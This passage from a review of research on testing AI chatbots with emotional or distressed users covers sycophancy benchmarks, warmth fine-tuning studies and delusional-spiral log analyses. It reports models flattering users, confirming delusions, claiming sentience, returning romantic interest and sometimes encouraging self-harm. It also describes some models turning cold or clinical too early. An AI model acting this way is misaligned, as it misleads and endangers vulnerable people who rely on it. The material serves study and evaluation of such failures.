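The models asked questions more than twice as often as the clinicians and reflected about a third as often. GLM was closest to the clinicians, with an average gap of 4.75 percentage points per move, compared with more than 9 for the other two.

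Part of this may come from the experiment. Under their instructions, the models had to keep to two sentences and either ask a question or reflect, but never both in one turn. The judge was instructed to count a lone "okay" as shared understanding, and people say "okay" a lot in spoken sessions. These rules can't explain all of it, because the models followed the same instructions when they led whole sessions with a simulated patient, where questions fell to 46.0% of turns and reflections rose to 44.8%.

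The researchers say they are describing how models behave, not setting a standard for correct practice, and they did not measure whether any patient got better. Clinicians in a room can also see a client's face, so they may need to ask less. They have countertransference of their own too, so a model that copied them perfectly would copy some of their distortions. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), which compares nine models with human responders, therefore treats the human replies as a baseline rather than as correct answers.

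Models can also differ from therapists in opposite directions. The chatbots in the Scholich study, from May 2024 and without a therapist's instructions, asked about half as many questions as therapists, while the *Move by Move* models asked more than twice as many. The size of the gap doesn't show which of these is worse. *Move by Move* narrowed its gap by offering the moves to the models as tools, but even closing it wouldn't prove that a model had improved.

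In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which differences between language models and human therapists are bad. They used 259 conversations in motivational interviewing, a style of therapy that draws out a client's own reasons to change, which earlier researchers had labeled as high or low quality. Problem-solving was 9.2 percentage points less frequent in the high-quality conversations. GPT-4 did it 31.9 points more often than the average therapist, and well more than therapists did even in the low-quality conversations. But therapists in the high-quality conversations asked about clients' experiences 9.9 points more often, so by this measure a model that asks a lot of questions might be doing well. Other schools of therapy could rank the same habits differently.

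### Mistaking warmth for distortion, and harm for kindness

A tester can mistake ordinary warmth for a distortion. Iftikhar and colleagues classify phrases such as "I understand" as "deceptive empathy," reasoning that a model has no self that could understand. One counselor said that a good therapist uses words like "I'm sorry to hear that," but that the same words feel wrong from an AI. This objection may be a good reason for chatbots not to claim feelings, but it is about who is speaking, so it applies to a sympathetic reply whether or not the reply gives the user bad guidance.

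Training a model to avoid such phrases could make it colder without making it safer. In simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 both confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of their turns. But in representative exchanges, Claude was more dismissive of the user's emotions, scoring 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.5. One of the psychiatrists in the Jafari study warned that a safe reply can be so cold that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again.

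The opposite mistake is to miss the harm in a reply because the reply sounds kind. The other four models Aquilina and colleagues tested often validated the user's emotions in delusional conversations, but 73–81% of those validating replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. In the matched conversations without a delusion, the figure was 28–38%. A judge that scored only warmth would have rated many of the harmful replies highly.

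A harmful reply can look like ordinary help. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 simulated conversations run by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior. Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but most still helped too readily with farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent.

### A working criterion

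Both mistakes come from scoring a reply's tone, so a better test would score what the reply endorses. A reply endorses a claim or plan by treating it as true or wise, and the endorsement is unwarranted if neither the known facts nor anything the user has said supports it. Telling the woman whose husband read her messages "That sounds like an awful evening" sympathizes with her without endorsing her account of the fight. "You're right that you overreacted" does endorse her account, though nothing she has said supports it.

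Let E be the percentage of a model's replies that contain an unwarranted endorsement. The tester writes each message in a neutral and an emotional version and sends both to the tested model and to a reference model. The distortion due to the tested model's disposition is then

D = (E emotional − E neutral, tested model) − (E emotional − E neutral, reference model)

In an invented example, the tested model's rate rises from 10% with neutral wording to 30% with emotional wording, while the reference model's rate rises from 8% to 13%. The rises are 20 and 5 points, so D is 15 points. With 200 independent replies in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error for D would be about 10 points either way. With 50 in each, it would be about 19 points, and a D of 15 could easily be due to chance.

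The tester subtracts the reference model's rise because emotional wording can raise E for other reasons. For example, a judge may mistake sympathy for agreement. If that happens equally often with both models, the subtraction removes its effect. The difference between the two models' rises is the same kind of interaction that Gelso and colleagues looked for using filmed clients.

The two versions of a message must give the model the same opportunity to go wrong. In the conversations that Aquilina and colleagues generated, Llama-3.3-70B confirmed a delusion in 41% of its turns when the user had one and in fewer than 6% when the user did not. Much of that gap comes from the design, because a user without a delusion gives the model nothing to confirm. Their figures on directing users toward help are easier to interpret, since the user reached the same level of danger in both versions. At that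 stage, OLMo-3-7B suggested help at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion and in only 22% of those with one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 showed no such drop, so the delusional messages had not simply made help seem unnecessary.

D does not detect faults that the two models share. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reference model's rate had gone from 12% to 32%. D would be zero, even though both models gave unwarranted endorsements to nearly a third of the emotional messages. This could easily happen, because developers train their models on similar kinds of ratings. An earlier version of the same model, from before training on ratings, would share less of the fault, but it might make more mistakes because it is less capable.

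D is also zero for a model that endorses 40% of bad claims regardless of wording, if the reference model's rate doesn't change with the wording either. A tester should therefore report all four rates along with D. The messages should include some in which the user is right, because a model could bring E down to zero by never agreeing with anyone.

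## Testing whether emotional disclosure makes a model agree too readily

The simplest test compares single replies. A tester sends a model one message, scores the reply, then starts a new conversation with a slightly different message. Nothing carries over between the conversations, so a consistent difference between the replies must come from the wording.

### Adding a feeling, then a wrong belief

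A tester can ask a chatbot whether the Earth is flat in three ways: with the question alone, with "I'm feeling down about everything lately" before it, or with that sentence before it and a statement after it that the user thinks the Earth is flat. If the model makes more mistakes when the user mentions the feeling, emotion has made it less accurate. If it makes still more when the user also states the wrong belief, it is deferring to the user. To check whether sadness makes the model defer more than it otherwise would, the tester also needs a version with the wrong belief and no feeling.

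In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used this design on models they had trained to sound warm. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o itself. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer. The researchers compared each warm model with its original.

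The researchers drew 500 trivia questions, 500 questions about common misconceptions, 500 medical questions, and 125 questions about conspiracy theories from four existing sets. They wrote five sentences for each of eight contexts, such as sadness, anger, closeness to the chatbot, or high stakes, and attached them to the questions at random. Each question had 18 versions, because it appeared in each of the eight contexts and with no added context, both with and without a wrong belief.

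GPT-4o was instructed to mark a reply correct if any part of it contained the right answer, so a model could sympathize at length and still pass. Two of the researchers marked 235 replies themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 90% and 86% of them.

### What warmth training did to accuracy

When nothing was added to the questions, the warm models made more errors than the original models on all four sets. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusts for the model and the question set. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points, averaged over all the contexts, when the user stated a wrong belief.

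The University of Oxford's public summary, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, gives an example in which a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. One original model said he had killed himself in Berlin. Its warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many people believe he did escape.

The paper's abstract describes the increase in errors as "+10 to +30 percentage points", which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. The results for each model, which appear in Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), explain most of the difference. The table shows how much higher each warm model's error rate was than its original's, in percentage points.

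| Model | Question alone | With sadness | With wrong belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

These are plain averages, so they differ slightly from the regression's figures. When the user expresses both sadness and a wrong belief, four of the five models are within the abstract's range of 10 to 30 points. When the user just asks the question, only Mistral-Small is in that range. The range therefore describes the harder conditions, not the usual effect of warmth.

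Oxford's summary also says that warm models were "around 40% more likely" to agree with wrong beliefs, a relative increase. When the user stated a wrong belief and nothing else, the original models made errors about 24% of the time on average and the warm ones about 32%, an increase of 8.6 percentage points, or somewhat over a third.

### How much of this is due to sadness

The 11.9-point gap for sad users includes errors that the warm models would have made anyway. The criterion D from the previous section removes them by subtracting the gap without emotion from the gap with it, which gives 11.9 − 7.43, or about 4.5 points. (D now counts factual errors instead of unwarranted endorsements.)

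The 4.5-point average combines very different results. From the table, D is 12.7 points for Llama-8B, 11.2 for Qwen-32B and 6.7 for Llama-70B, but −1.8 for GPT-4o and −6.0 for Mistral-Small. The warm Mistral-Small answered 72.5% of questions correctly when the user was sad and 67.9% when the user mentioned no feelings. So warmth training made three models more sensitive to sadness, but not the other two. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five, which might mean that stronger models resist the effect, though one model is weak evidence for that.

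When users expressed sadness, the original models' error rate rose by an average of only 0.6 points. On factual questions, at least, an ordinary model from 2024 was about as accurate with sad users as with others, and the problem appeared only after warmth training.

A higher error rate also doesn't necessarily mean more agreement, because a sad user who states no belief gives the model nothing to agree with. The table makes it possible to separate the two roughly. Adding a wrong belief widened the average gap by 1.8 points without sadness (from 6.8 to 8.6) and by 3.4 points with it (from 11.3 to 14.7). Sadness therefore made the warm models agree with wrong beliefs about 1.6 points more often. Most of the accuracy loss for sad users occurred whether or not they had suggested an answer.

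### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the fine-tuning had not simply weakened their safety training.

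Reply length was another possible explanation. The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter ones contained more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the average gap only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. If training on these conversations were enough to cause the errors, the cold models should have made them too, but their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the errors didn't come from the conversations or the training procedure. The instructions for the cold style asked for direct, information-focused answers, which may have improved accuracy and hidden some damage from the fine-tuning.

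Finally, they took three original models and, without fine-tuning them, asked for warmth in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Accuracy often fell, but less consistently than after fine-tuning. The preprint reports that Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 10.3 when the user was both sad and wrong. Llama-70B gained 4.4 points on plain questions but lost 3.7 when the user was both sad and wrong. So the effect doesn't require fine-tuning, at least in some models.

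Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that a control was missing. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. Llama-8B lost 9 points on the misconception questions in both cases. A small DeepSeek model lost 14 points on trivia after training on the original replies and only 5 after training on the warm ones. They conclude that the main cause of the losses is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, rather than warmth.

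This is difficult to reconcile with the cold models, which trained on the same kind of conversations and did fine. One possible reason is that the unaltered replies came from early versions of ChatGPT, while GPT-4o had rewritten both the warm and the cold ones. A model that imitates weaker replies may get worse. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations.

Their objection weakens the 7.43-point figure more than D. If fine-tuning damages a model's answers to calm and sad users equally, the subtraction cancels the damage. But Shi and colleagues tested emotional wording directly, on models they had fine-tuned with data closer to the test questions. They wrapped 1,664 questions in sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks. On trivia, misconceptions and medical exam questions, the effect of emotion on the warm models ranged from 3 points better to 5 points worse than its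 effect on the original models. With only 100 to 200 questions from each set, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

Such scores can fall for reasons other than the model agreeing with something false. In one of their results, the original Llama-8B's accuracy on a set of medical reasoning problems fell from 43% to 29% when the user sounded emotional. In some cases, it had sent the user to a crisis service instead of answering the question.

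Ibrahim and colleagues concede that commercial developers may train for warmth more carefully than they did, and that few real messages may combine a personal disclosure, a feeling and a factual question. The pairings are artificial. Someone's bad month at work has nothing to do with where Yves Saint Laurent was born, so a model has little reason to spare that person's feelings about it. The five models also all date from 2024, and the questions all have clear answers.

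### Sycophancy in personal advice

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, extended the idea of sycophancy to questions without a checkable answer. They drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. They call a model socially sycophantic when it protects the user's face too much, whether by affirming the user or by avoiding any correction or demand.

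Their benchmark, ELEPHANT, has five measures. Four of them apply to 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly online. GPT-4o classified each reply by whether it showed the behavior being measured. The table gives the percentage of replies that did. The models' figures are averages over eight models.

| Behavior | Example or explanation | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
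| Emotional validation | reassures the user without any criticism | 22 | 76 |
| Indirect language | hedges, or suggests instead of telling | 20 | 87 |
| Indirect action | recommends coping when the user could change the situation | 17 | 53 |
| Accepting the framing | helps a user become "more fearless" after a near miss with a car | 60 | 90 |

The fifth measure, moral endorsement, uses the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The models said the writer was not at fault in 42% of the cases where the forum had blamed the writer. In one case, the writer had left bags of trash on a tree branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable."

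These gaps are large, but the people in the comparison were not therapists. One of them, asked about a boyfriend who vaped and seemed to be lying, wrote, "End it." A counselor would probably hedge more and validate more often, so a model that behaved like one could score as highly sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues say they don't treat the human answers as correct.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the measures can distinguish kindness from flattery. A model wrote 50 pairs of replies to ELEPHANT's questions. Both replies in a pair opened with the same sympathetic sentence and used the same reasoning, but one ended with a justified conclusion and the other simply took the user's side. The validation score flagged all of the justified replies and 96% of the flattering ones, so it was detecting the sympathetic opening. The framing score flagged only 10% of the justified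 replies and 88% of the flattering ones.

That success didn't last when the researchers varied the style. The framing score flagged between 70% and 96% of correct replies across five styles, and 96% of the flattering ones. The researchers also wrote 200 cold replies designed to score well on ELEPHANT. These did, but the researchers' own judge found that more than half ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared. Pulipaka and colleagues are promoting a rival benchmark and built the examples themselves, but the result agrees with the earlier point about scoring what a reply endorses instead of its tone.

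It also matters for newer work that relies on ELEPHANT, such as *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which applies the scores for validation, indirectness and framing to every released training stage of three model families. A rise in validation from one stage to the next could mean more flattery, more ordinary sympathy, or both.

### Judging a stranger and judging the user

ELEPHANT compares models with people, so the gaps it finds between them may partly reflect different moral views. A model that is lenient toward everyone would look sycophantic even if it never changed its opinion to please anyone. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself. They tested seven models without special warmth training, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

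They first showed a model a post from r/AmITheAsshole and asked it to comment on the narrator's actions. They then sent it the same post with no instructions, as though the user had written it. In one post, the writer was a juror who recognized the defendant as someone who had been a jerk in college, kept quiet about it, and pushed the other jurors to convict. When a model commented on the narrator, it called this highly unethical and possibly illegal. When it replied to the user, it remarked on how intense the experience must have been and mildly reminded them that jurors should be impartial. When told that the user had been feeling sad, it said that some satisfaction was understandable.

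A tester could do the same with the woman whose husband had been reading her messages. The model would first comment on a stranger's account of the fight and then reply to the woman. If it pointed out the word "again" only in the stranger's account, that would show it could detect the problem but left it out of its reply to her.

Across 200 posts, the models often dropped their criticism when they addressed the user. Claude did so in 27.7% of the cases where it had found the narrator at fault, and Llama in 46.3%. Some of these cases may not show the models agreeing too readily, because Li and colleagues asked for an evaluation in only one of the two conditions. Their test of emotion avoids this problem because it compares two replies to the user.

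For that test, they added a note to the system prompt about how the user had been feeling lately. Compared with no note, the models dropped their criticism 12.9 points more often on average when the note described loneliness, 10.3 points more often when it described distress, and 7.8 points more often when it described joy. Much of the increase may therefore come from telling the model anything personal about the user. The 5-point difference between loneliness and joy is probably a fairer estimate of what vulnerability adds, and it is close to the 4.5 points that sadness added for the warm models on factual questions.

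The models differed a great deal. Gemini's increase was 17 to 25 points, depending on the emotion, while Llama and Claude changed least. But when the distress appeared in an earlier user message instead of the system prompt, Claude dropped its criticism 16 points more often. A tester who used only the system prompt would have concluded that emotional disclosure barely affected Claude.

Li and colleagues also used 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. With these posts, emotional notes rarely turned a model's disagreement into agreement. More often the model stopped taking a position, for example by moving to a broader and safer theme. The researchers call this evasive sycophancy. When GPT-4o had disagreed with a post, a note that the user was angry made it 63 percentage points more likely to take no position. However, GPT-4o had disagreed with only about 38 of the posts, so the increase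 amounts to about 24 replies.

A test that counts unwarranted endorsements misses evasive replies, because they endorse nothing. To catch evasion, a tester has to decide beforehand what objection a good reply would raise, or get the objection from the model by asking about a stranger in the same situation, and then check whether the reply being tested leaves it out.

### Whether current models still do this

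Models released in the fall of 2026 are still sycophantic, though less is known about how they respond to emotion. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 390 scenarios where a simulated user pressed for agreement. The share of conversations with at least one sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6-Astra at 27.4%. About two thirds of the failures were mild enough to fix by removing a single clause.

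These rates don't measure how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that a DeepSeek model had failed. They also didn't compare emotional users with calm ones, so the study can't provide a value for D. Li and colleagues' comparison could provide one, but its newest models are from 2025.

The study suggests that tests of single replies miss many failures. Of the failures the judge identified, 94% came after the model's first reply. A model can therefore answer an upset user's opening message well and still give in when the user insists.

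### What sycophantic advice does to people

A sycophantic reply can be harmless if the user ignores it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 people in total, that measured how sycophantic replies affect users.

In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict in which Reddit users had blamed the narrator, and imagined being that person. Each then read an AI reply that either approved of the narrator's behavior or agreed with the Reddit users. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the approving reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right than the others did, and 1.45 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects held whether the reply sounded human or machine-like.

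In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models did, and another to do so less often. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. Participants who talked to the sycophantic version felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make repairs. The sycophantic version mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain these effects.

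Participants reported their intentions right after the conversation, and some who said they wouldn't apologize may have done so later. The experiments also didn't include a group that received no advice, so part of the difference could come from the less sycophantic chatbot talking people out of their positions rather than the sycophantic one hardening them. The researchers chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid upsetting anyone, so the experiments can't show whether people in real distress would be more easily swayed or would care less about a chatbot's opinion.

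In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic advice about 9% higher, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who relied on users' ratings to find this distortion would probably conclude that the sycophantic version was better.

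## Testing how a model's conduct changes over a long emotional conversation

The woman whose husband reads her messages might write to a chatbot every evening for a month. If the chatbot agrees on the first evening that she overreacted, she may ask on the tenth how to stop provoking him. Its reply then draws on a long transcript in which she and the chatbot have both treated her behavior as the problem. A tester who read one reply alone might find it only slightly too agreeable.

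A long conversation can change how a model answers the same message. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, sent GPT-4o a message about whether it was conscious. With no earlier conversation, it replied that it had no emotions or consciousness. When the same message followed a 116-turn conversation in which a user had come to believe that reality was a computer simulation, GPT-4o called itself "an emergent mind."

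### Building the test

A tester starts by writing profiles of fictional users. Aquilina and colleagues collected 40 published cases in which a chatbot had reinforced someone's delusion, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to recombine features of those cases into 30 profiles. Each profile describes the user's background, vulnerabilities, delusion, and behavior as their distress grows. Over 16 turns, each conversation moved from no distress to mild distress, then to distress that disrupts daily life, and finally to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. Varying how quickly the distress grew made no detectable difference to the average results.

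The tester then needs a source of user messages. A simulated user, which is a language model with a profile to follow, can react to what the tested model writes, but every model then has a different conversation. A fixed script gives every model the same messages, but the messages don't change in response to the replies. Real chat logs contain messages from real people, but another model wrote the earlier replies.

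Most tests run for 5 to 30 turns, but harmful conversations can last much longer. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations must account for most of the messages.

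A model judge scores every reply, for example on whether it contains an unwarranted endorsement. The tester then compares how quickly the score rises with how quickly it rises in a neutral conversation of the same length, because models also change in conversations where nobody is upset. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially from their usual assistant persona.

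### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs 100 emotional conversations and 100 neutral ones in which the user plans a kitchen renovation. The users' claims are equally doubtful in both sets. The table gives the percentage of replies that contain an unwarranted endorsement. The numbers are invented.

| Turn | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 10 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Neutral | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

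If t is the turn and E the percentage, the slope of the best-fitting line is

slope = Σ(t − mean t)(E − mean E) / Σ(t − mean t)²

The slope is 2 points per turn (320/160) for the emotional conversations and 0.5 points per turn (80/160) for the neutral ones. The difference of 1.5 points per turn adds up to 24 points between turn 4 and turn 20.

As with single replies, the comparison is fair only if the model has the same opportunity to go wrong each time. The tester can ensure this by sending the same test message at each of the five points, scoring the reply, and then removing the message and reply before the conversation continues.

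The 500 replies of each type are also not 500 independent pieces of evidence, because replies within a conversation resemble each other. With m replies per conversation and a correlation of ρ between them, n replies are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating an average rate. If ρ is 0.4, the 500 replies are worth about 192. For the slopes, the simplest solution is to calculate one for each conversation and compare the 100 emotional slopes with the 100 neutral ones.

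Fitting a straight line can also hide a failure in the middle of a conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in three-turn conversations with users who said they meant to treat their own medical problems. Grok 4.3's share of unsafe replies rose from 14.8% in the first turn to 25.8% in the second, then fell to 12.0% in the third. A line through these points slopes slightly downward, even though a later reply was unsafe in 24% of the conversations where Grok's first reply was safe. That figure was 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

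### Tests of repeated pressure

The earliest tests of sycophancy over several turns measured how long a model holds a position. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations in which the user keeps challenging the model. Its two measures are the turn at which the model first abandons its position and the number of times it changes sides.

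Pulipaka and colleagues object that the user in SYCON Bench never gives a good reason to change position. A model that ignores all evidence would therefore score as well as one that changes position only when given a good reason. The judge also labels each reply separately as for, against or neutral, so it can miss a model that concedes a little more each time without changing sides.

*SPINE* (2026) applies pressure for up to 25 turns, and each challenge responds to the model's previous reply, which is closer to a real argument. But upset users often don't argue. They add details, ask for reassurance and treat the model's agreement as settled. Tests with deluded users come closer to this behavior.

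### Users who develop delusions

One of Nicholls's team played "Lee," a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. The researchers then sent five models 12 test messages, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns, or all of it. In one message, Lee proposed stopping his psychiatric medication. Raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on risky behaviors, such as accepting Lee's delusion, and on safe ones, such as suggesting outside help.

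GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with half of the history and 2.12 with all of it. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more as the history grew, and sometimes took responsibility for the earlier replies. A test with no history would have underestimated both GPT-4o's risk and the caution of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant. However, the researchers collected only one reply for almost every combination of model, history and message, and all of the history came from one story.

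In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages in the voice of a stressed, isolated man who slowly becomes psychotic, and sent one a day to each of 15 models. Four psychology students rated every reply. The table shows when six of the models first treated the man's experiences as a possible clinical problem, and when they first advised him to use the chatbot less or stop.

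| Model | Day of first clinical framing | Day of first advice to step away |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | never | never |

Claude Haiku 4.5 responded on day 3, when the man had described only mild oddities, and Sterna and colleagues consider this premature. Once it had settled on a clinical view, Haiku offered almost no emotional support. GPT-5.1 Instant recognized the crisis and comforted the man warmly, but never suggested that he talk to it less. These faults resemble the two directions of countertransference, in which a therapist withdraws from a client or gets too close. Claude Opus 4.5 combined warmth with regular advice to step away, so a model can do both. However, the raters agreed poorly on emotional support, and each model had only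 one conversation.

In the Aquilina simulations, several models also recognized deluded users' distress but rarely directed them to help. When the researchers asked models to assess the user before replying, the models rated these users as moderately distressed in 88–99% of the last four turns. In conversations with a delusion, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer suggestions of help (a correlation of −0.44). In conversations with distress but no delusion, they were associated with slightly more (0.26). The researchers suggest that each premise a model accepts makes it harder for the model to object later. This is plausible, but the correlation could also arise because some models both accept more premises and suggest help less often.

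### Logs of people who were harmed

Unlike simulations, logs record what chatbots have done in real conversations. The log study included 19 people, some from a support group, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labeled each message for 28 features, which the researchers had developed by reading the logs.

They found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. This probably overstates the problem, because they counted summarizing what the user has said as sycophantic, and therapists do that constantly. Such summaries appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages. They also counted claims that users or their ideas had some grand significance, which appeared in 37.5% of chatbot messages and are harder to excuse.

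All 19 people expressed affection for the chatbot and treated it as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Chatbots' declarations of love may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may talk longer and prompt more declarations. The study can't show which explanation is right. It also has no logs from heavy users who came to no harm, so it can't show which patterns are specific to harmful use.

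Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of those cases. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% in one place and 33.3% in another.

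In *DelusionEval*, much the same team (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the logs to test newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. They chose 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users. They gave each model the real transcript up to one of the user's messages, scored its reply, and returned to the original transcript for the next message.

The original chatbots had shown delusional behavior, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, in 86.2% of the scored replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Only about half of that difference can be credited to the newer model, because the researchers had picked these stretches for the original chatbot's bad behavior. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same transcripts, its rate was 50.3%. GPT-5.4 still did much better than this fairer baseline. Newer or larger models were not always better.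 Claude Opus 4.7 made romantic or otherwise relational statements in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Longer histories made several behaviors worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added the 350 preceding messages. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and the rate of relational behavior by about 6, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behavior. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy.

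The newest models in these studies of delusion came out in the first half of 2026, so the results may not hold for the models people use now.

### Three causes that look alike

A model that begins a conversation well and ends it badly may have been disposed to endorse delusions from the start, but shown it only once the user mentioned one. Grok 4.1 Fast is probably an example. In the Nicholls study, its average risk score was already 1.65 with no conversation history, and adding the history made no statistically significant difference.

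Another possibility is that the model's opening instructions, the system prompt, lose their influence. A model generates each token using attention, which assigns every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights were equal, a 300-token system prompt would receive 10% of the total weight after 3,000 tokens and 1% after 30,000, which is about the length of Lee's conversation.

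Real models don't spread their attention evenly over the text. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) measured attention in LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply but dropped significantly from one turn to the next. The model also followed its instructions less well as the conversation continued. The paper reports that these changes happened together, which doesn't prove that the loss of attention caused the change in behavior.

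The third possible cause is adaptation to the user. Language models pick up patterns from the text they are given, which is why they can follow a user's preferred style without retraining. The same ability lets them adopt a user's beliefs. Given 50 turns of Lee's conversation, GPT-4o began to use his vocabulary of "glitches" and "layers of reality" as though it were shared.

A tester can separate these causes by sending the same test message after different conversations. The table shows the results to expect if each cause acted alone.

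| What comes before the test message | Standing disposition | Fading instructions | Adaptation to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the instructions | distorted | sound | sound |
| A long neutral conversation | distorted | distorted | sound |
| A long emotional conversation | distorted | distorted | distorted |
| The same, with the instructions repeated at the end | distorted | sound | distorted |

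Repeating the instructions gives the least certain evidence, because a reminder can help even when the model hasn't forgotten them. *ContextEcho* found that a reminder of the assistant persona improved even models that had barely drifted. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a more direct method, which removes a persona from the system prompt but leaves its traces in the conversation. If the model then stops acting as that persona, the traces alone were not enough to sustain it.

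GPT-4o most likely became riskier with Lee because it adapted to Lee, whose language it copied closely. Fading instructions can't explain the change, because Nicholls and colleagues gave the models no system prompt. But they didn't test a neutral conversation of the same length, so part of the change could come from length alone. The adjustment in *DelusionEval* has a similar gap because it accounts for what the earlier chatbot had written but not what the user had written. The remaining effect could therefore come from the user's messages or the length.

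Researchers can also track drift in a model's activations, which may reveal a change before it appears in the text.

### How realistic the tests are

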